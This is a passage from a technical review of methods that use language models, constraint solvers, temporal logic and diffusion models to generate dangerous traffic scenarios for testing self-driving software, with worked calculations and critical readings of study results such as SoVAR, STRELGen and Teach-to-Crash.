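40 = 10 × 3 + ½ × a × 3² = 30 + 4.5a, so a ≈ 2.2 metres per second squared

That is within the limit. If the other car started 50 metres away, it would have to accelerate at 4.4 metres per second squared. Even at its maximum acceleration, it would cover only 43.5 metres in three seconds, so the solver would report that no solution exists. Z3 can also identify a set of conflicting conditions, which could help a tester or a language model repair the request, though Rong and colleagues do not describe using this feature.

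Scenic's random draws cannot give this answer, because even after thousands of failures the tester doesn't know whether the scenario is impossible or just unlikely. Random draws are also inefficient when the conditions are tight. If the other car could start anywhere in an 80-metre range and arrived at about 12 metres per second, around 3% of draws would bring it to the conflict point within a tenth of a second of the ego vehicle. With three independent conditions that tight, about one draw in 37,000 would succeed.

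Z3 took roughly a hundredth of a second to solve scenarios with 40 to 70 constraints. GPT-5 took about three and a half minutes to write everything the system needed for one scenario, but it only does this once per template. The descriptions contain named parameters, such as the distance at which a car brakes, so the tester can fill in new values without calling the language model again.

### Re-solving as the ego vehicle drives

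Once the run starts, the ego vehicle may not keep to 20 metres per second. Suppose that after one second the ego vehicle abruptly slows to 10 metres per second. It has 40 metres left and will arrive four seconds later. By then the other car has covered 11.1 metres, so it is 28.9 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 12.2 metres per second. If it kept to the original plan, it would reach the point in two more seconds, with the ego vehicle still 20 metres away. Solving again from the current positions and speeds gives a new plan:

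28.9 = 12.2 × 4 + ½ × a × 4², so a ≈ −2.5 metres per second squared

The other car now has to brake, and the two cars arrive together as requested. But the other car reaches the conflict point at 2.2 metres per second instead of the 16.7 in the original plan. Those are very different tests, and the conditions allow both because they don't include an arrival speed.

Rong and colleagues call this arrangement a closed loop, meaning that the surrounding traffic responds to the ego vehicle within a single run. To measure the value of re-solving, they ran four scenarios with and without it. They wrote the constraints by hand, so language model errors did not affect the results.

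| Scenario | Success with one plan made at the start | Success with re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead turns into a driveway at a set distance from the ego vehicle | 19% | 81% |
| Oncoming car turns across the ego vehicle's path into a driveway | 99% | 96% |
| Car leaves a driveway and crosses the ego vehicle's path | 66% | 99% |
| Car leaves a driveway and joins the ego vehicle's lane | 76% | 76% |

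The average rises from 65% to 88%, but nearly all of the gain comes from two scenarios. Re-solving matters most when the car ahead has to turn off at a set distance from the ego vehicle. With a fixed plan, the ego vehicle slows behind the car ahead as that car slows for the turn, so the gap never shrinks to the required distance. With re-solving, the car ahead waits until the ego vehicle comes closer before turning. This meets the specification but is not typical traffic behavior. Rong and colleagues kept the motion physically feasible but did not measure how realistic the traffic was. They attribute the small drop in the oncoming-car scenario to the solver sometimes finding no solution during a run. They don't report the number of runs, so the drop could also be due to chance.

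Re-solving still requires an assumption about what the ego vehicle will do next. The system adds conditions on the vehicle's future motion, such as not reversing. The published prompt also has GPT-5 replace the ego vehicle's constant speeds with constant accelerations, which the solver also chooses. This extra freedom can make an impossible request look possible. In the example with the other car 50 metres away, the two cars can meet after 3.33 seconds if the other car accelerates at its limit and the ego vehicle brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared. The solver would accept that plan, although nothing makes the system under test brake. A solution therefore shows that the scenario will happen if the ego vehicle moves in a particular way, which it may not do.

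If the solver finds no solution at a tight tolerance, the system tries wider ones and reports a failure only if the widest also has no solution. A tester who asks for a gap of exactly 20 metres may therefore get one that is only close to 20 metres.

### The test on 80 descriptions

The main experiment used 80 descriptions of an ego vehicle and one other car at a junction between a road and a driveway. The other car yields in 24 descriptions, goes ahead in 24, stops and then goes in 24, and brakes in front of the ego vehicle in 8. The researchers used 20 descriptions to develop their prompts and the other 60 for testing. The study does not name the driving policy that controlled the ego vehicle. A hand-written program checked whether each run had the right routes, interaction and trigger, with a tolerance of either 5 metres and 2 seconds or 2 metres and 1 second.

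The solver-based system produced more correct scenarios than ProSim, a learned model of traffic, and did especially well on the stop-and-go family. Its success rate is unclear because the study gives no percentages for this experiment, only a chart of the number of correct scenarios in each family, with a scale that runs to six. The system failed on more than half of the 60 test descriptions if the chart covers all of them, but its success rate could be much higher if the chart covers a smaller selection.

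The comparison with ProSim is also limited. ProSim cannot place cars at the start of a scenario, and its language input could not handle these descriptions. The researchers therefore gave it the first second of motion from the solver's plan and then, once a second, the planned position four seconds ahead. Even with these targets, ProSim missed the timing, for example by accelerating too slowly to reach the conflict point. This is good evidence that a model trained on ordinary traffic follows exact instructions poorly. It doesn't show how much the solver adds to the language model, because the study did not test GPT-5 without a solver. A strong model that can write and run its own code might handle the arithmetic for two cars quite well.

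The researchers also tested one description in which the other car had to start braking when each vehicle was at a chosen distance from the conflict point. They varied both distances from 15 to 60 metres in steps of 5, which gives 100 combinations. According to Rong and colleagues, the solver-based system succeeded with every combination, while ProSim systematically failed when the ego vehicle's distance was short, even under a more lenient criterion. A search for failures has to cover the whole range of a template, and short distances are often the most dangerous.

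### Correct solutions to the wrong constraints

A solver guarantees only that its values satisfy the constraints, which may misstate the original description. In an example from the appendix of Rong and colleagues' paper, the description puts a driveway 250 metres in front of the ego vehicle, but the constraint starts the ego vehicle 100 metres from the turn. This is probably an editing slip, since the same description appears elsewhere in the paper with 100 metres. Z3 would solve the constraints whether or not they matched the description, and the simulation would look reasonable.

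Leaving out a constraint can be just as harmful. In the shorthand, each vehicle has its own t1, and the two are unrelated unless a line such as `A0(t1) == A1(t1)` links them. Without that line in the earlier example, both cars would still reach the conflict point, but they might arrive several seconds apart. The solver would then report success even though the scenario had no near miss.

Some descriptions are unclear. One of the 80 has the other car pass the conflict point before the ego vehicle starts to turn, although the ego vehicle is driving straight. The constraint that the language model produces is then a guess at what the writer meant, and the solver applies it like any other constraint.

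The representation also prevents vehicles from moving sideways within their paths, so they cannot swerve, drift over a line or squeeze past an obstacle. Rong and colleagues introduce their problem with an example of a cut-in, but none of the 80 descriptions includes a lane change. When the solver reports that no solution exists, that result applies only to vehicles that move in this simplified way.

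Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's errors can carry through the system, but they do not measure them separately. Their success rate does not distinguish between mistranslations, solver failures and runs in which the ego vehicle behaved unexpectedly. An earlier system shows more clearly where the errors arise.

*SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to extract facts from US crash reports and the Z3 solver to calculate the vehicles' trajectories. GPT-4 picks driving actions from a list, such as following a lane or turning left, and the researchers wrote the constraints for each action in advance. Further constraints make both vehicles reach the collision area at the same time. The solver calculates new trajectories for each road, so one report can produce scenarios on several roads. If the system reused a fixed left turn on a wider road, the car could end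 up in the oncoming lane.

Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's output with manual records for 150 reports. GPT-4 extracted the speed limit correctly every time and the type of crash in 90.67% of cases, but it got the drivers' actions right only 76.33% of the time and their lanes 77% of the time. Many of the errors involved actions that the report only implied, such as when it said that a car crossed the double yellow line but not that the car was then driving against the traffic. The prompts included definitions and rules, and without them GPT-4 got only 55% of the driving actions right. Newer models would probably do better, but the facts a solver most depends on were among the hardest for GPT-4 to extract.

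They then tried to reconstruct 150 crashes on three different roads each, 450 attempts in all. They succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at intersections, 82% on straight roads and 72.7% at T-junctions. The trajectory-planning program itself crashed in only 6 of the 78 failures. It produced trajectories in the other 72, but in 63 of these the simulation showed the wrong type of collision, such as a rear-end crash instead of a frontal one, and in 9 a vehicle illegally crossed a line. The success measure appears to assume that GPT-4 read the drivers' actions correctly, in which case errors in reading the reports would lower these rates further.

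Guo and colleagues also used 200 reports to test version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo driving software in the SORA-SVL simulator. The scenarios led to 25 collisions, compared with 4 when the surrounding traffic moved at random during the same ego journeys. Some of the collisions were not Apollo's fault because they involved a car that broke the traffic rules. The surrounding vehicles followed fixed trajectories, so the planned conflict could disappear if Apollo slowed early, as in the runs without re-solving at Waabi.

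### Logic programming and checks on the draft

Z3 handles continuous quantities such as speeds and distances well, but in these systems it must be given the order of the manoeuvres in advance. *Answer set programming*, a form of logic programming, can also search for the order. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the solver finds a set of events consistent with all of them. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique without a language model, starting from a specification in OpenSCENARIO DSL. A specification for overtaking might require one car to begin behind another in the same lane, move to the lane on the left, get ahead and return.

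The solver plans on a coarse grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide, adding time steps one at a time until the plan meets every requirement. The grid allows lane changes, which the Waabi system leaves out, but it ignores most of the physics of driving. A motion planner therefore turns the plan into realistic movement in the CommonRoad simulation environment. A monitor then compares the recorded motion with the original specification and rejects any run that doesn't match, because a plan that satisfies every rule on the grid can still fail when simulated cars follow it.

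Bartocci and colleagues tested seven specifications and generated ten scenarios from each. All 70 matched their specifications, but those from any one specification were very similar, which can make for a poor test suite. The solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. The researchers then drew starting distances and other limits at random and generated 50 scenarios per specification. These scenarios varied much more, but some runs broke the specification and others timed out. Timeouts were especially common for an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to stay in its lane.

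In *ML-SceGen* (2025), an answer set solver creates the traffic scenario, and a language model then changes the numbers to make it more dangerous. These changes may break the conditions the solver enforced, so a separate script has to check the final values. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a workflow with no solver, in which the language model writes a Python script to synchronise trajectories and convert a time-to-collision into a distance. A script is enough when one formula gives the answer, as in the example with two cars. When several vehicles have timings that depend on each other, the language model has to work out the order of the calculations, and the script does not normally detect that a request is impossible.

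A further option is to check the language model's draft before solving it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that the constraints in the Waabi system get no such check. In their system, a language model drafts a logical specification that guides changes to traffic from a learned model, and a program checks the draft against five rules. For example, it rejects a draft if a speed or acceleration is outside physical limits, if the attack is already present in the original traffic, or if the ego vehicle responds to an attack before the vehicle could have noticed it. Each error message names the clause and the rule it broke, and the language model gets up to three attempts at a correction. The system never runs a draft that still fails.

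With this process, Zeng and colleagues produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that their data could represent. They checked validity with programs that shared no code with the specification. The result covers the whole system, so it does not show how many errors the five rules caught. The rules cannot catch every mistranslation. If a description specifies a gap of 20 metres and the language model writes 30, the draft can pass all five rules because both gaps are physically possible.

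## Steering a learned traffic model with logical formulas

Solver-based systems meet exact timing requirements, but their vehicles move in simplified ways, such as along fixed paths. Another neurosymbolic design generates motion with a neural network trained on recorded traffic, which reproduces how real drivers merge, hesitate and keep their distance. Without guidance, the network mostly generates uneventful driving, so a logical formula describes the dangerous event and an optimisation program steers the network towards traffic that satisfies the formula.

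The network is usually a *diffusion model*, the type of AI behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded trajectories in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. To generate new traffic, the network starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It also receives the road map and the vehicles' recent motion, so the generated traffic fits the scene. Different starting noise leads to different traffic, so a car that waits at a junction in one sample may pull out in another.

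### Robustness as a target

The program needs to know how close the traffic is to satisfying the formula. *Temporal logic* provides operators such as "at some time" and "at all times", and *robustness* measures by how much a recorded motion satisfies or violates a formula. Take the formula "at some time the gap is below 2 metres" and a run with gaps of 6, 3.5 and 1.2 metres at three successive moments. The margin at each moment is 2 minus the gap:

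2 − 6 = −4, 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, 2 − 1.2 = 0.8

One close moment is enough to satisfy the formula, so the robustness is the largest margin, 0.8. It is positive, so the formula holds. For "at all times the gap is below 2 metres", the robustness would be the smallest margin, −4, and the formula would fail. Joining two formulas with "and" also takes the smaller of their robustness values, and "not" reverses the sign of the robustness.

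If a formula requires the gap to fall below 2 metres, a yes-or-no check gives the same answer for a closest gap of 2.1 metres as for one of 50. Robustness is −0.1 in the first case and −48 in the second, so a program can calculate which small changes to the motion would bring the event closer. When a formula joins conditions with "and", the calculation may compare a margin in metres with one in metres per second, so the choice of units affects which condition the program works on.

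Zhong, Rempe and colleagues built an early system of this kind, described in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (2022). They wrote driving rules in *signal temporal logic*, which applies these operators to measured quantities such as speed. At each of 100 denoising steps, their program shifted the vehicles' planned accelerations and turning rates by a small, capped amount in the direction that raised robustness. They trained the model on nuScenes, a public dataset with about 5.5 hours of city driving, and ran it on 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. The simulation was closed-loop within each run because every vehicle replanned twice a second in response to the others.

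| Rule | Rule violation, without → with guidance | Deviation from recorded driving | Vehicles that crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30.1% → 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30.1% → 17.9% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30.1% → 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30.1% → 45.5% |

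The deviation column compares the spread of accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) with that in the recordings, and lower is better. Guidance reduced violations of every rule, but in three of the four cases it made the driving less realistic. Zhong and colleagues consider some of this trade-off unavoidable, because driving far below the speed limit on a city street is unusual. These requests were mild, and a tester who wants a near miss is asking for driving much further from the recordings.

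### How STRELGen searches for a dangerous scene

Signal temporal logic is awkward for crowded scenes. With 20 cars and 15 pedestrians, "some car comes close to some pedestrian" expands into 300 conditions, one for each pair. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra et al., 2026) presents STRELGen, a system that uses a logic with operators for space as well as time. It represents the scene as a changing network of road users, with links between those that can interact. The operators include *reach*, which requires a road user of one kind to be within a given distance of one of another kind, and *surround*, which requires one group to enclose another.

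The original version of this logic could not give a useful robustness value for conditions such as "is a pedestrian", because a road user either is one or isn't. Bonin and colleagues therefore give each type of road user a *colour* and attach colours to the parts of a formula. The program evaluates each part only for road users of the right colour, and the numbers come from quantities such as speed. Their formula for danger to pedestrians and cyclists amounts to this:

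```
at some time:
    a vehicle (car, motorcycle or bus) moving fast
    has within the safety distance
    a pedestrian or cyclist who is moving
```

Suppose "fast" means above 10 metres per second, with a cap of 25 to exclude unrealistic speeds. A car passes at 14 metres per second while a cyclist within the safety distance rides at 3. The car is 4 above the threshold and 11 below the cap, and the cyclist is 3 above standing still. The robustness at that moment is the smallest of these margins, 3. The program then takes the highest value over all moments and, in a slightly smoothed form, over all road users, since one dangerous encounter is enough.

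In this definition, distance acts only as a cut-off. A car that passes the cyclist at the edge of the safety distance scores the same as one that nearly hits him. If no cyclist is in range, the value is minus infinity, so the program has no direction to follow. Bonin and colleagues say the robustness also reflects how close the trajectories come, so their software may use a smoother version.

STRELGen doesn't adjust the denoising steps. It searches for starting noise that leads to the wanted event, using a type of diffusion model that always turns the same noise into the same traffic. The search maximises

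J(z) = ρ(G(z)) − λ × ½‖z‖²

Here z is the starting noise, a long list of numbers. G(z) is the traffic the diffusion model makes from it, and ρ is the robustness of the formula for that traffic. The penalty ½‖z‖² is half the sum of the squares of the numbers in z, and it grows as the noise becomes less probable, because the model draws each number from a bell curve centred on zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

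For example, if z has 100 numbers, an ordinary random draw has a penalty term of about 50. With λ at 0.01, a scene with robustness 0.8 and ordinary noise scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A scene with robustness 1.0 but very unlikely noise, with a penalty term of 90, scores 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so J is higher for the less extreme scene. The search uses *gradient ascent*, repeatedly changing z a little in the direction that raises J fastest. If the formula still does not hold after a fixed number of steps, the program draws new noise and starts again.

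People wrote all the formulas in this study, although a language model could draft them, as in the system by Zeng and colleagues.

### The test on three scenes

Bonin and colleagues used Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 short recordings from six American regions. The model receives five seconds of motion and generates the next six. The researchers picked three scenes from the recordings with the largest number or greatest variety of road users, and assigned one formula to each. They generated 30 samples per formula with guidance and 30 without, and counted a "potential collision" whenever a vehicle came within 0.9 metres of another road user.

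| Formula | Potential collisions without guidance | With STRELGen |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle near a moving pedestrian or cyclist | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fast vehicle with a slow one ahead | 5 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fast car surrounded by slow cars | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The share of samples that satisfied their formula rose from about 13.6% to 100%. The guidance clearly has an effect, particularly for the slow vehicle ahead, although the rise from 0 to 5 could conceivably be chance. Because each formula was tested in only one scene, differences between rows may come from the roads and traffic as much as from the formulas.

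STRELGen's 100% satisfaction rate follows from its design, because it restarts until the formula holds. Drawing unguided samples and discarding the failures would also reach 100%, after about seven draws per scene on average (1 ÷ 0.136). Each step of gradient ascent generates the traffic once and then traces the calculation backwards, so a guided search of more than seven steps could take more computation than drawing and checking. The study does not report the number of restarts, which is needed to compare the two. Guidance should have a much larger advantage for events that occur in one sample in 100,000, but none of these formulas describes an event that rare.

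All 90 guided samples satisfied their formulas, but only 31 included a potential collision, so satisfying a formula also doesn't guarantee a near miss. The 0.9-metre threshold may make that count unreliable. Bonin and colleagues measure distances between road users from centre to centre. If they did so here too, two cars 0.9 metres apart would already overlap, and the count would miss most ordinary rear-end crashes, in which the centres are over four metres apart. The five unguided cases in the second row would then probably reflect a flaw in the traffic model that let vehicles drive through each other.

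The model generates all the vehicles together, with no ego vehicle driven by a system under test, so the experiment shows risky traffic but no system failures. To test a driving system, engineers would have to let it control one of the vehicles, and the danger could then vanish if the system braked early, as with SoVAR's fixed trajectories. For future work, Bonin and colleagues suggest searching for noise that makes a particular driving system fail.

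They judged realism by looking at the trajectories. They also tried adding formulas against sudden turns and overlapping vehicles, but found that penalizing improbable noise was enough. This penalty checks realism only indirectly, because probable noise produces realistic traffic only to the extent that the model is accurate. They propose using the method to find which events a traffic model can produce. A successful search would show that the model can produce an event, but a failed one would prove little, whereas a constraint solver can prove that no solution exists.

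### Rare behaviour in a model of ordinary traffic

The Argoverse 2 recordings total about 763 hours and probably include few or no crashes. A model trained on them can still combine familiar elements in new ways, such as hard braking from one recording and a short gap from another. It has much less data on the last second before an impact, when drivers do things they rarely do otherwise.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares reconstructed real crashes with crashes from two earlier generators, both built on models of ordinary traffic. Strive searches a model's internal variables for collisions, much as STRELGen searches the noise. *LD-Scene* (2025) steers a diffusion model with an objective written by a language model. Both generators produced collisions,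 but the vehicles did not behave as they do in real crashes. Before real crashes, vehicles mostly slow down, increasingly so as the impact approaches. In the generated crashes, the attacking vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the ego vehicle and showed little emergency response.

Peng and colleagues' own system, CrashSim, uses real crashes to guide a diffusion model. Given an image of a traffic scene, a vision-language model picks a vehicle and a plausible conflict. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash and adapts its relative motion and timing to the new road. Emergency response made up 22% of the sequence in CrashSim's scenarios and 12% when the researchers removed the retrieval step, both short of the 32% in real crashes. The real crashes used for comparison seem to come from the same collection as the retrieved ones, which would explain some of the agreement.

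The researchers used CrashSim to generate more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios and tested five planners on them. A planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's path. In closed-loop simulation, with each planner updating its path every half-second, the best and worst planners' scores differed by 0.58 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes traffic. The dangerous scenarios therefore separate the planners far better, but the ranking may not hold on real roads.

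Another approach puts dangerous examples into the training data. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) trains its model on about 10,000 recorded snippets, 10,000 simulated dangerous ones and about 500 real dangerous ones. The paper aims for a short time-to-collision without contact. It warns against judging a generator by its collision rate alone, since a model can keep that rate low by producing uneventful traffic.

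A model that can produce an event may still produce it too often or too rarely. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines driver models that assume deviations from expected acceleration follow a bell curve. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common in the data as the bell curve predicts. A standard bell curve predicts about six in ten million, so they would make up roughly 4% of all measurements. Emergencies are much rarer than that, so measurement noise or poor estimates of the normal spread probably account for part of the gap.

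This figure does not carry over to diffusion models, because their output need not follow a bell curve even though they start from bell-curve noise. They have a milder version of the problem. According to *Radial Tail Repair* (2026), they may reproduce the bulk of the data well and still misstate how frequent or strong extreme events are. The 13.6% in the STRELGen test therefore describes the traffic model and is weak evidence of how often such scenes occur on the road.

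Some guided methods also estimate how often the events they generate would occur. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does this for climate data. For extreme heat with a probability of about one in 100,000, its guided estimates averaged 1.05 times the reference value, with a spread of 0.13, while unguided sampling averaged 2.57 times, with a spread of 7.03. A traffic version could estimate how often a formula holds in the model's traffic, but any error in how the model represents rare driving would carry over into the estimate.

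### Requests in ordinary words

Testers would rather type a request than write a formula. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023) had GPT-4 turn the request into a small program that scored the traffic, and used the score to guide a diffusion model. The system took about a minute per scenario and could not detect when the score measured the wrong thing. *LD-Scene* later added automatic debugging, which makes the guidance code more reliable.

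*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from late 2024, to write scenario code for highway-env, a simple driving simulator. It then uses reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to train the other vehicles to interfere with the ego vehicle. The code scored 80.17 out of 100, but an OpenAI model graded it, and only a quarter of the marks were for matching the description. The trained attackers caused collisions in 70.78% of runs, compared with 62.84% for an earlier method. These attacks are stronger, but they may or may not resemble what drivers do. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), notes that the field lacks measures that cover both realism and how closely a scenario follows the request.

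*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both how well the traffic follows instructions and how realistic it is. It adds small control modules to two existing traffic models, a diffusion model and one that predicts motion step by step, as a language model predicts words. The modules accept either text or a rough sketch of the path. Text reduced the average distance from the intended path by 27% for the diffusion model and 10% for the other, while sketches reduced it by 65% and 83%. Realism scores rose slightly in every case, but the instructions described what the recorded vehicles had done, so following them also made the traffic more realistic.

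In a further test, the researchers gave vehicles manoeuvres that differed from the recording. Vehicles performed the right type of manoeuvre about 70% of the time with either text or sketches, but they ended up an average of 2.4 metres from the intended path with text, compared with 0.4 metres with sketches. Text was good enough to request a lane change but not to place it precisely, which matters because a near miss can depend on a metre or two. The text module used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and learned from noisy automatic captions, so a stronger model with better captions might make text control more precise.

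The conflict between control and realism also appeared when *ECoSim* transferred rare behaviour, such as tight merges and aggressive U-turns, to new scenes. The collision rate was 32% when the program assigned the behaviour to random vehicles and 16% when it chose vehicles in similar surroundings. Many of the remaining collisions happened because the model carried out the rare manoeuvre even when traffic left no safe room for it.

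## Searching for failures with feedback from the simulator

In most of the systems described so far, the result of one test doesn't influence the next scenario. A language model can write fifty dangerous-looking cut-ins in a row even if the system under test handles all of them easily, because it doesn't receive the results. Search methods use each result to choose what to try next. A language model can take part in such a search if a program adds the results of earlier simulations to its prompt before it proposes more scenarios.

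A language model can replace a genetic algorithm's operators, which alter and mix old scenarios at random. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes language-model calls in this role as learned proposals rather than blind changes. These calls are expensive, so systems that use them often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates.

### What feedback adds to general knowledge

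The most detailed evidence on what belongs in the prompt comes from systems simpler than self-driving cars. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses language models to search for violations of 21 requirements for simulated machines, such as an automatic transmission and an aircraft's ground-avoidance system. Each requirement is a temporal-logic formula, and the search tries to push its robustness below zero.

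One requirement is that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. To find a violation, the model chooses seven throttle values and three brake values. When the prompt contained only unnamed numbers and their scores, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt included the input names and the requirement, it needed 1.4. Most of that gain comes from general knowledge, since full throttle without braking is an obvious way to exceed the limit.

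Feedback made a clearer difference with a harder requirement: if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for thirty seconds, the car's speed must stay under a limit for the first four. When the prompt gave only names and scores, the model succeeded in nine runs out of ten, after 33.9 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the recorded speeds, the model succeeded in all ten runs and the average fell to 15.3. Adding the moment at which each simulation came closest to a violation cut the average to 9.7. More detail did not always help. For one requirement about a line of cars, the model succeeded in ten runs with only names and scores, but in seven with the full prompt.

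Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues then compared the larger GPT-5 mini with random sampling and the tools from a 2025 competition. They ranked methods by success rate and then by number of simulations, and the language model came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six, it succeeded at the first attempt in every run, before receiving any feedback. But for one neural-network controller, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs, after 38.6 simulations on average, while the language model succeeded in only one. The language model did worst where the input names revealed little about the inputs' effects, or where the score stayed flat over much of the search space.

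### PAFOT, a genetic algorithm on a grid

Road traffic offers far more choices than ten throttle and brake values. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) reduces these choices by placing the ego vehicle in the middle of a nine-cell grid. Each cell is as long as the ego vehicle and as wide as its lane. A scenario is a list of instructions for two other cars, each giving a cell to move to and a speed. This keeps the cars near the ego vehicle, whereas earlier search methods used many simulations just to bring them there.

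PAFOT's genetic algorithm scores each scenario by combining the shortest estimated time to a collision, the smallest distance between vehicles, a safety-distance measure and the length of the run. It makes new scenarios by swapping a car between two old ones or replacing a single instruction, and it keeps the best quarter of each generation for the next. PAFOT also tries close variations of scenarios that score well, and restarts from random scenarios if scores stop improving.

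Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which normally drives background traffic. They ran each method ten times:

| Method | Scenarios | Crashes | Simulated hours | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAFOT | 4,945 | 3,981 | 38.68 | 103 |
| AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic method | 4,327 | 2,438 | 54.73 | 45 |
| Random | 4,000 | 997 | 60.47 | 16 |

PAFOT is clearly better than random testing here, but a quarter of the random scenarios also ended in a crash, so the autopilot was easy to make fail. The grid also puts cars very close to the ego vehicle. If a car of the same length is in the centre of the cell ahead, its rear bumper touches the ego vehicle's front bumper.

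### Teach-to-Crash, one batch at a time

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) keeps PAFOT's grid but replaces the genetic algorithm with two language models. GPT-5 nano, called the Student, writes scenarios in batches of ten. GPT-5 mini, a more capable model called the Teacher, gives advice when progress stalls.

Each of the two other cars gets six pairs of numbers, a speed in miles per hour followed by a cell. Each pair applies for ten seconds of a one-minute run. One example begins like this:

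```
car 0:  [32, 1], [32, 2], ...
car 1:  [28, 5], [28, 4], ...
```

Car 0 starts ahead and to the left of the ego vehicle (cell 1) with a target speed of 32 miles per hour. Car 1 starts on the right (cell 5) with a target of 28. After ten seconds, car 0 heads for the cell directly in front of the ego, while car 1 moves to the front right. If the ego is travelling much faster, it has to brake, and car 1 blocks it from swerving right. Four more pairs of cell and target speed for each car fill the rest of the minute.

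A checking program discards scenarios with the wrong structure and moves out-of-range speeds and cells back within their limits. Across both experimental setups, 8,991 of 9,000 scenarios reached the simulator, a far higher rate than language models achieve when they write Scenic programs. This rate depends on a restricted format that cannot describe a pedestrian or a red light. The checking program also doesn't test whether both cars are heading for the same cell, although the prompt includes an instruction to avoid this.

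After each batch, the system looks at the last ten scenarios. It computes the share that crashed and the average time from the start of the run to the crash. The paper calls this second figure "time-to-collision", but it is elapsed time, not the gap divided by the closing speed. For runs without a crash, the system uses an estimate. It then compares both figures with a checkpoint, which holds the values from the last time the search was making progress:

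```
crashes improving:  share ≥ 90%   or  share ≥ checkpoint + 2 points
timing improving:   time ≤ 12 s   or  time ≤ checkpoint − 1 s
stalled:            unless both are improving
```

Suppose the checkpoint is 80% and 18 seconds, and in the next batch nine of the ten scenarios end in a crash, after an average of 17.5 seconds. The share of crashes has reached its target, but the time has fallen by only half a second, so the search counts as stalled. The Teacher then reads the last ten results and writes one line of guidance, such as having one car move in front of the ego while the other blocks the side. The Student's next prompt includes this line, and the checkpoint does not change until a batch meets both targets.

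This rule is very strict about timing. The average crash came after 17.4 seconds in one setup and 19.2 in the other, well above the 12-second target, so the search usually had to improve by another full second to count as progressing. As a result, the Teacher's guidance shaped 78% of all scenarios in the first setup and 90% in the second. The design reserves the stronger model for occasional use, but the system called it after most batches.

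### The comparison with PAFOT and ChatScene

Ghazal and colleagues compared Teach-to-Crash with PAFOT and with ChatScene, which assembles stored Scenic snippets and receives no feedback. They ran each method ten times per setup on Town06, a CARLA map with roads of four to six lanes. CARLA's autopilot drove the ego vehicle, with a target speed of 60 miles per hour in setup A and about 48 in setup B. The table gives averages over both setups, except where marked.

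| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision hit rate (share of scenarios that crash) | 90.79% | 79.09% | 64.03% |
| Collision discovery rate (crashes per simulated hour) | 136.21 | 179.44 | 42.49 (setup A) |
| Average time until the crash | 18.31 s | 23.71 s | 30.32 s |
| Novelty (0 = identical scenarios, 1 = nothing in common) | 0.547 | 0.338 | 0.522 |
| Distinct crash scenarios per run | 404.4 | 245.8 | 244.2 |

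Teach-to-Crash had the highest hit rate in both setups, and the differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance. The hit rate includes crashes that no driver could have avoided, and it doesn't measure how often the autopilot would fail on the road. The autopilot was again an easy target, because the study set its following distance to 5 metres, a headway of 0.19 seconds at 60 miles per hour.

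PAFOT's higher discovery rate is harder to interpret. In setup A, it averaged 161.81 crashes per hour, compared with 127.68 for Teach-to-Crash, but the difference was not statistically significant. PAFOT's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 69.12, compared with 14.99. In setup B, PAFOT's lead was larger and significant, but its reported rate of 197 crashes per hour is inconsistent with its crashes coming after 25 seconds on average. At that average, an hour of simulation could have contained only 3,600 ÷ 25 = 144 crashes, even if every scenario had crashed.

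The discovery rate should follow from the hit rate h and the average time until the crash t, because a run without a crash lasts 60 seconds:

crashes per hour = 3,600 × h ÷ (h × t + (1 − h) × 60)

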